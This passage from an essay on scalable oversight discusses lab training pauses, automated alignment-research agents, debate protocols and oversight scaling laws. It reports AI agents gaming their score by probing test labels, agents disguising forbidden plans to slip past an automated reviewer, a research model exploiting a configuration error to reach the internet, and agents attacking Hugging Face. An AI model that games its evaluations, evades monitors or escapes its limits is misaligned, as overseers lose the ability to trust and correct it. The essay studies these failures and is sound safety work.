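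Developers' explanations varied. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing, which may be true but is also the kind of local explanation that Shah had in mind. Pachocki looked for a more general cause of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had respected a rule against manipulating people but had taken other actions against the spirit of their training, which he used to illustrate how alignment training can fail in situations it did not cover. His essay, published within two months of the attack, shows that developers do not always stop at patching individual faults.

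But these incidents were easier to interpret than a failure by human raters would be. Anyone who saw the agents breaking into a company could tell something was wrong. If raters approve bad work because they can't see its flaws, there may be no comparable event to investigate.

The first recognised sign may have come in 2024, when Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF could make wrong answers harder for people to catch. If so, the warning has already lasted more than two years, longer than OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. Yet there is no documented case of a laboratory responding by putting a scalable oversight method into production, and a sign that researchers recognise is of limited use if the people who decide how to train the next model don't act on it.

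### When the need would be greatest

Raters could begin to fail long before their failure is dangerous. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the effort needed to stay safe at a given level of AI capability. He expects it to be low for the first AI systems about as capable as people, highest for systems mildly to moderately more capable, and lower again for those far beyond human ability.

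He expects a low tax at first because systems roughly equal to people would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. They would struggle to build up power of their own, and struggle even more to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time far more capable systems arrived, their predecessors would have worked out much of the theory of how to align and supervise them. The danger lies between these stages, when AI might speed up capabilities research much more than safety research. Capabilities are easier to measure, which makes research on them easier to automate.

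On this account, the reserve would matter most for systems somewhat beyond human ability. Raters would probably have started to struggle earlier, giving developers more warning, but research might be moving so fast that little time remained. Developers could also be relying on AI systems for safety research just when those systems were better at improving capabilities.

Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this view, and his argument concerns threats to humanity's survival, so lesser harms could peak sooner. The later fall in the tax also depends partly on AI systems becoming good at questions that experiments can't settle. A reader objected that models do best where there are clear right answers and might stay comparatively bad at philosophy in the lead-up to superintelligence. Safety work involves many questions of this sort, so the period of high demand could last longer if models stayed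 bad at them.

Cotton-Barratt recommends political work now so that laboratories and governments can later coordinate on accepting a high safety tax. Slowing down is one way to do this.

### Can laboratories buy time?

A short warning would matter less if developers could stop when they saw trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work in 2026, but only for weeks.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in summer 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published that account on 18 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The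 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause lasted eleven days.

Anthropic's delay is longer. At the end of November, it said it had moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January for its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this gives the company an extra six weeks, and that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

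Six weeks is about 7% of the twenty months between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and less than 3% of RLHF's full lead time to InstructGPT. OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted 25 days. Delays of this length could give a laboratory time to finish or extend a method it already had, but the record gives little reason to think they would be long enough to develop a new one.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by extending the monitoring it already used on some of its riskiest training runs. By 18 August, about a month after the attack, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models above a certain capability. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It could move quickly because it already had working monitors and knew which behaviour to look for.

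Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones. UNN reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Even two weeks could matter, since Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait, so the rule may slow research by less than 14 days.

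A longer slowdown would probably require competitors to join in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capability improvements so that work on risks can catch up, although KTVU quotes him calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". A joint statement reprinted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposes that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight. It also acknowledges that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

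If coordination did provide a year or two, the comparison with the table would change considerably. OpenAI needed about that long to turn RLHF into a standard product once it had GPT-3, though debate has already taken far longer. The extra time would help only if laboratories used it to work on oversight methods. In 2026 OpenAI used its pauses mainly to secure its research environments and expand monitoring. Anthropic is using its extra weeks partly to build computing systems that protect its models from theft, but it has also moved technical staff to alignment.

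## Could the methods be invented when they are needed?

A short warning would be enough if a laboratory could develop a working oversight method soon after noticing that it needed one. One reason to think it could is that laboratories can make money from a method that makes models more useful, so they may develop it without help from safety researchers. The other is that AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they might invent in days what would take people years.

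### Would laboratories find the methods themselves?

Fabien Roger, the sceptic who debated Rohin Shah in February 2025, thought laboratories would adopt useful methods unprompted and ignore the rest. He argued that if debate gave better feedback on average, the many people working to improve RLHF would notice and use it.

He took a similar view of MONA, which he thought was so obvious that any laboratory with problems caused by long-term planning would come up with it on its own. He expected the laboratory's engineers to design a version for their own task and to gain little from reading about experiments on toy problems.

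Roger listed three kinds of progress that would change his mind. Shah had some confidence in each of them:

- Researchers might develop a method that improves feedback on real tasks at little cost, but is hard enough to get working that laboratories would not bother by default. Shah thought this was the main case for debate and about half the case for MONA.
- They might gather enough evidence of a method's safety benefits to persuade laboratories to use it even without a measurable gain in quality. For Shah this was the other half of the case for MONA.
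- They might make AI systems better at work that matters for safety, such as conceptual research on alignment. Shah thought debate could do some of this too.

Shah based his point about debate's "fiddly design decisions" on his own team's attempts to train two models against each other. With MONA, the biggest open question was how an overseer should approve a step whose benefit comes much later. He thought nobody had tried to answer it, and that lessons from early work on it would carry over to real systems.

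Roger later conceded part of his argument. The two agreed that some debate research was worth doing, such as testing whether debate prevents subtle reward hacking that standard tests of feedback miss. But Roger still doubted that hidden reward hacking over long tasks would affect the AI systems that laboratories use to speed up safety research. He would have advised laboratories to spend the money on other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible.

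The commercial argument is weakest where raters have already fallen behind. A laboratory that measures quality by human approval won't see the benefit of a method that catches errors people miss. Its better-supervised model might even get lower ratings, because it no longer gives the confident wrong answers that raters liked.

RLHF is a mixed precedent. Laboratories adopted it for commercial reasons, as Roger would predict, but researchers had already worked on it for years before any product needed it.

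### Can AI systems invent oversight methods?

Anthropic tested this directly in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model well using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor, and the strong one for an AI system too capable for humans to judge reliably. Both models were small, with half a billion parameters in the weak one and four billion in the strong one, and their main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers was better.

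The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained with the method − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model that supervised it.

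Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers were adjusting existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so the test questions partly guided their search.

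The agents' methods did less well on other tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the best one. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the large model's own opinions was too crude. The experiment shortened only the part of lead time before production use.

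The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, though they caught and disqualified the entries.

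### Repairing known failures

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined more practical problems. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about thirty minutes on a single processor, and sharing their results. Any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities was automatically disqualified.

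The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, however, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as evidence that agents can give people more methods worth refining than people could come up with themselves, rather than as a direct contest.

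In a further trial, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about sixty hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covers only those ten failures.

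Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most cases were harmless, with an agent rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these plans produced a leading result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

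Neither study had agents invent a method for supervising work that nobody can check. Chen and colleagues count scalable oversight among the hard-to-supervise tasks, and chose their ten failures because tests for them already existed. Anthropic likewise calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. AI can now search for methods quickly and cheaply when a good test exists, but a laboratory whose raters are failing on fuzzy tasks would have to build the test first.

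### Leike's case for automated researchers

Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, had made the wider case for automating this research in *Alignment is not solved*. He accepts that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough for them to trust it with the work. If people could eventually solve the problem, so could an AI researcher of equal ability, and many copies of it could work at once.

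Leike argues that people could supervise this automated researcher because its work would be in their own field and at their own level. A specialist in alignment can read an alignment experiment and see whether it makes sense. He also expects models to reach this level through many small improvements, so developers can adapt their safeguards along the way.

His team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but he does not think that rules out automated research. Much of the field has measurable goals. For example, researchers can score weak-to-strong methods by how much of the performance gap they recover, and use automated audits to test how a finished model behaves. An agent that lacks the judgement to pick promising ideas could try many and keep those that work, and other agents could repeat the most interesting experiments. He adds that such decisions take up only a small part of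 his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would help a great deal.

### The case that AI research would mislead its reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a plan like Leike's could lead researchers to confidently declare a dangerous model safe, even if no AI system was trying to deceive them.

1. An automated research programme must eventually produce an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Developers use that estimate to decide whether to deploy the model.
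2. Nobody can measure the answer directly. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new model. People judge such questions badly.
3. Agents that learn from those judgements will learn the mistakes in them, and the errors that survive training will be mostly those that reviewers miss.
4. Some of the remaining errors will be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, for instance, and so alert the model under test.
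5. The errors will also be correlated, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Combining many pieces of research will then make people more confident than they should be.
6. In most sciences, later results expose a mistake. Here the exposing result could be the deployment of a misaligned model, so the agents have to do this work reliably the first time.

Correlated errors can matter even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be one in five. A reviewer who read every paper carefully might never notice the shared theory.

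Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that human alignment research is free of these errors. But they think AI would make the problem worse by adding sources of correlation and producing far more papers for people to combine. They expect the risk to grow once agents design the measures as well as optimise for them, since a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

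The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often AI-written alignment research contains errors that experts miss. The agents in the weak-to-strong study exploited their measure in ways its designers had not foreseen, but the designers caught the exploits. This supports the worry about flawed measures more than the claim that reviewers would miss errors.

### Who would oversee an AI-invented oversight method?

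If AI systems invent an oversight method, somebody still has to decide whether it works. People can't check its verdicts themselves, because they can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones on the tasks it is meant for. They could ask an AI system to check, but they would need a way to supervise that system too.

Bowkis and colleagues face the same circular problem when they look for ways to train trustworthy research agents. One option is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. To confirm that it has, researchers would need either a theory that predicts how models generalise or a better way to evaluate the hard tasks. They suggest scalable oversight for evaluating those tasks, but it is still unsolved for this kind of work.

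Leike's proposal avoids part of the circularity, because checking a method is often easier than inventing it. Wen and colleagues could still follow their agents' ideas and spent far less time verifying them than they would have spent thinking of them. People can also test an oversight method without being able to check everything it will later supervise, by trying it on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. A method invented by people would have to pass the same tests, so AI authorship doesn't create the difficulty.

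Such tests cover only part of the problem, which explains why Leike counts scalable oversight as measurable while Chen and colleagues call it hard to supervise. Researchers can calculate performance gap recovered only for questions somebody has already answered, because it requires correct labels. They then have to make a fuzzy judgement about whether a high score on those questions predicts good supervision of harder ones. That judgement is harder when an AI system has optimised the method for the test, because the method may rely on some peculiarity of the test questions.

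Expert review is also less effective against correlated errors. A reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that human science depends on separate groups making different mistakes and criticising one another. Copies of one model provide much less of this. Asking agents to repeat an experiment many times, as Leike suggests, would expose results due to luck but not a mistake that every copy makes.

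The same reader doubted that people could find the fuzzy judgements they needed to check. An agent writing research code makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which odd results to mention. Reviewing all of them would take much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

Leike's case is therefore strongest while automated researchers are about as capable as their reviewers and produce no more than those reviewers can read. That period could be short. Leike warns that automated research may speed up capabilities so much that little time remains to work out how to align superintelligence. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest training agents to keep their work understandable, which would lengthen the period if it worked.

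### What is left to prepare?

Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) shows that the value of early human research depends on how it combines with the AI's work. In an additive model, total progress is the human contribution plus the AI contribution, so early human work might be worth very little if AI does most of the research. In a multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so their understanding multiplies what it achieves.

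Suppose AI eventually contributes 100 units of research for every unit people contribute. Doubling the human contribution would raise the total by about 1% in the additive model, from 101 to 102, but would double it in the multiplicative model. Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledges that both models are highly simplified, and the truth probably varies by task.

Chen and colleagues' results favour the additive model for problems with good tests. They started thirty runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in thirty others. The two groups did about equally well. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, by contrast, agents made faster progress when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas.

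Earlier human research seems to have helped the agents in both groups, because all of them began with a survey of the published literature. In one trial, agents working on sycophancy without the survey closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for agents that had it. Chen and colleagues ran each version once, so the difference is only suggestive. Their agents also relied heavily on the best-known work, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on the same kind of published technique. Published research on oversight could help later AI researchers in the same way, even if no laboratory ever uses the methods unchanged.

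Vladimir Nesov (2025) extends this point to unfinished work in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argues that even a very incomplete research programme can guide a future AI's research, and that without one people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement. This matters for oversight because that judgement is what people would be trying to check.

Readers raised two objections. One reader argued that if powerful AI is only a few years away, theoretical research takes time from work on existing systems, and guessed that this cut the value of long-term research by a factor of ten. The other objection was that AI researchers will pursue an unfinished idea only if somebody gives them the computing power. Laboratory leaders who ignore a line of research today may go on ignoring it. Outsiders could pursue it with publicly available models, but that would be harder if laboratories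 kept their best models and most of their computing power for themselves.

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for preparing early to automate safety work. He expects AI systems as good as top researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but he still wants a head start of at least a few months so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

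He recommends building automated safety procedures that a laboratory can run with each new model as soon as it finishes training. For instance, before using a new model to monitor others, the laboratory should have tests ready for whether the model would collude with them or deliberately underperform. He also wants researchers to write well-defined project proposals and design measures that are hard to game, because people may have to choose among thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand any of them.

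The order of the work matters too. If a model can recognise a test and behave well only while being tested, researchers need a way to detect that before they can trust any of their other results.

Some tasks would remain slow even with unlimited AI labour. Hobbhahn lists physical security, changes in a company's culture, and agreement to use scarce computing power on a safety method that requires large-scale training. Debate is such a method when laboratories use it to train models. An AI system might design a debate protocol in a week, but the laboratory's leaders would still have to take computing power from other projects to run it, probably when the rest of the company most wanted that computing power.

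AI may also become useful for oversight research later than for capabilities research. One forecaster gave ten research areas a score out of 10 for how readily AI could speed them up. Scalable oversight scored 4.8, while capabilities research averaged 6.5. These scores are little more than informed guesses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) addresses the broader question of which problems people can leave to future AI, covering the whole range that very rapid progress might bring, from new weapons to the rights of digital minds. They argue that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems but not all, because some will arrive before it does and some solutions are only feasible if people start early. They also expect human decision-making to lag behind. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would be like living through the past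 century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Laboratories could leave much of the engineering of an oversight method to later AI systems, including the coding and the search through design choices. They could not safely leave all of the testing to those systems, because they would need trusted tests to decide whether to rely on them. Researchers can build these tests most reliably while experts can still establish the right answers, so the tests are the part most worth starting early.

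## Do oversight methods keep working as models outgrow their judges?

An oversight method developed in advance is worth having only if it still works on models stronger than any that existed when researchers developed it. Debate has the best theoretical support. Mathematical proofs show that a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters, but people and language models only partly meet the proofs' assumptions. Experiments have found real but uneven gains, mostly on questions with known answers. One estimate puts debate's success rate barely above 50% when the supervised model is much stronger than its judge.

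### Testing a method before its models exist

Researchers can't directly test an oversight method on questions that nobody can check, because they couldn't score the result, and the method isn't needed for questions that anyone can check. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this in 2021, called "sandwiching", and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

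Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, experts check the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with much outdated and mistaken material, and the group has to separate the two. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

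Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which the oversight method was just conversation with a chatbot. Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
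| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. This was encouraging, because most oversight methods rely on an untrustworthy model being able to help its supervisor. But the participants were often overconfident. When their pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

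The experiment also left out one of the hardest parts of supervising a superhuman model, which is deciding when a method is reliable enough to trust without being shown the correct answers. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also used existing answer keys instead of experts, and excluded two of their ten participants, who did better unaided than the model.

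Sandwiching works only while there are experts more capable than the model. Leading models now score above 90% on the same exam questions, so researchers can no longer use those questions to sandwich them. Researchers can move to harder subjects or use weaker models as judges, but eventually they have to extrapolate from gaps between judge and model that they can measure to gaps they can't. How safely they can do so depends on why a method works, which researchers understand best for debate.

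### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each system sees a question and states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements. At the end, a judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information.

In one example from "AI Safety via Debate", two debaters answer the question of where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. Bali sounds better until the first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that both debaters considered strongest, not every argument about every destination.

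A long calculation shows how this saves the judge work. Suppose the question is what 12, 7, 25, 9, 14, 31, 6 and 18 add up to, and the judge has time for only one addition. Alice says the total is 132, and Bob says she is wrong.

1. Alice gives her running total after four numbers as 53. Bob agrees, so her mistake must come later.
2. She gives her total after six numbers as 108. Bob disagrees, so the mistake must be in adding the fifth or the sixth.
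3. She gives her total after five numbers as 67. Bob agrees. The only step still in dispute is the sixth, where Alice claims that 67 + 31 = 108.
4. The judge does this one addition, gets 98, and declares Bob the winner.

Alice could choose where to put the mistake, but if the numbers are right and the total is wrong, at least one step between them must be wrong. If her total had been correct, she could have given the true running totals, and Bob would have had no false step to point to.

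Each round halves the disputed part of the calculation, so the debate lengthens slowly as the calculation grows. Summing 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds and summing about a million takes twenty, and in both cases the judge checks a single addition.

Debates in ordinary language could narrow a disagreement in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version. A person can quickly check which version is in use without understanding the rest of the code.

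### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show how much debate could extend a judge's abilities. A judge working alone can answer only questions they can work out themselves. A judge who checks one AI's answer can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as sudoku puzzles. If both sides of a debate play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that covers roughly everything a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

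The theorem treats the judge as an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They infer that, at least in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict what developers can train a model to do.

Later work measured how little the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob either accepts it all or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge needs to read only the location of that step, its two inputs and the result Alice claims for it. For a computation of s steps, the number of bits (yes-or-no facts) the judge must read is at most:

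log₂(s) + 3

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify which step Bob chose, and the other three bits are the two inputs and the result. A computation of about a million steps therefore needs 23 bits, and one of about a billion needs 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if debate can decide a problem efficiently, it can do so with this kind of slowly growing effort. This is an attractive property if human attention is the scarce resource, as it was for the code reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied.

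Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes this assumption for a smaller class of problems. It proves that the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a code change, they would have to document how and why every part of the program works, which loses much of the benefit of judging only one dispute.

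Other assumptions are harder to remove. The judge must be able to trust the evidence that debaters reveal. Debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Training must also lead the debaters to good strategies rather than tricks that happen to work on the judge. The approach relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

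The judge must also get the last step right. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a single AI system, without an opponent, answering challenges from a human judge who makes mistakes. Each extra check makes it less likely that a false claim gets through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a judge carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they will complete ten checks without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

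Debate can avoid this build-up of errors because the judge may need to check only one step. The judge must be able to check that step without the rest of the argument, as with a single addition. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues summarise, each judge saw one step of a longer argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

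### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In the addition example, Bob could work out every running total himself, but in a harder case, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that neither side can judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice can still claim that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but not which one. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where she is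 telling the truth, and she will win.

In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, dishonest debaters arrived at arguments whose flaws their opponents couldn't find. This problem is especially troubling for models stronger than their judges, because their arguments may naturally contain many steps that are hard to verify. The judge can't tell an honest argument of this kind from a dishonest one, because the opponent finds no flaw in either.

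In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and the reward grows with the size of Bob's error. A human judge settles the last round.

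Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the argument as a whole is wrong while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. To beat him, Alice has to find a claim he is badly mistaken about. Whichever she picks will probably be true, so his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

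Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this protocol. An honest prover can win if she has a suitable way to break down the problem and can answer all the parts. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who uses obfuscated arguments, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

The honest prover's breakdown must be stable, meaning that the conclusion must not depend too precisely on how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Suppose two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. A few flawed studies would not change the answer, so the argument is fairly stable. A proof with a hundred essential steps is much less stable, because a small chance of error at each step could add up to a large chance that the conclusion is wrong. If every breakdown the prover can find is unstable,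 the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct. This errs on the side of caution, but a laboratory that used the protocol would lose some correct answers, which adds to its alignment tax.

The protocol also costs computing power. The bound on the estimator's effort grows in proportion to:

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

Here q is the number of smaller claims in each round, n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds and η is the error the designers will tolerate. Halving the tolerated error makes the bound four times as large. Adding one more claim per round makes it more than eight times as large, because the estimator has to cover every combination of true and false claims. Debaters therefore have to break problems into a few parts at a time. These are theoretical upper limits, so a trained model might need much less, but this isn't guaranteed.

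### What experiments with language models found

The theory does not establish whether people and language models behave enough like its ideal judges and debaters. An experiment by Irving and colleagues gave an early hint in 2018. A judge that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. However, the judge was a simple image classifier, and the debaters could not lie about a pixel.

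Khan and colleagues produced the best-known result with language models, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of language model judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which must hold if debate is to improve along with the models.

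Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and weaker language models judged in place of humans. The researchers compared debate with judges answering alone, and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had read a text that the judges had not. On the other tasks, where everyone saw the same question, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate.

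In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge lacked information that the debaters could supply. A person supervising a superhuman model may have all the information and still not be clever enough to use it. Kenton and colleagues' weaker results on tasks of that kind are therefore more relevant to the insurance argument, because they are closer to the problem a reserve method has to solve.

In experiments where the AI system could choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use, a single consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. Judges of a debate were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a correct one. Debate may therefore help guard against confident errors even when it does little to improve average accuracy.

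Kenton and colleagues prompted models to debate but did not train them to win, and any reserve method based on debate would involve such training. The models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for false answers. Training models to win could make the honest debater better at exposing lies, or the dishonest one better at telling them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported gains in 2026, but those gains do not establish how debate would perform with people judging superhuman models.

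Experiments from September 2026 suggest that judges still vary a good deal. Zhang and colleagues had one language model challenge another's answers to very difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the experimenters told the other model to defend wrong answers, the challenger rejected most of them. No people took part, so the results provide little evidence about how often a human judge would make a mistake.

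### Measuring the effect of a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. They compared each model's skill at the games with its general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time.

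| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping, in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate scores highest only because it has an easier baseline. A judge who chose at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In the other games, a random player would almost never win.

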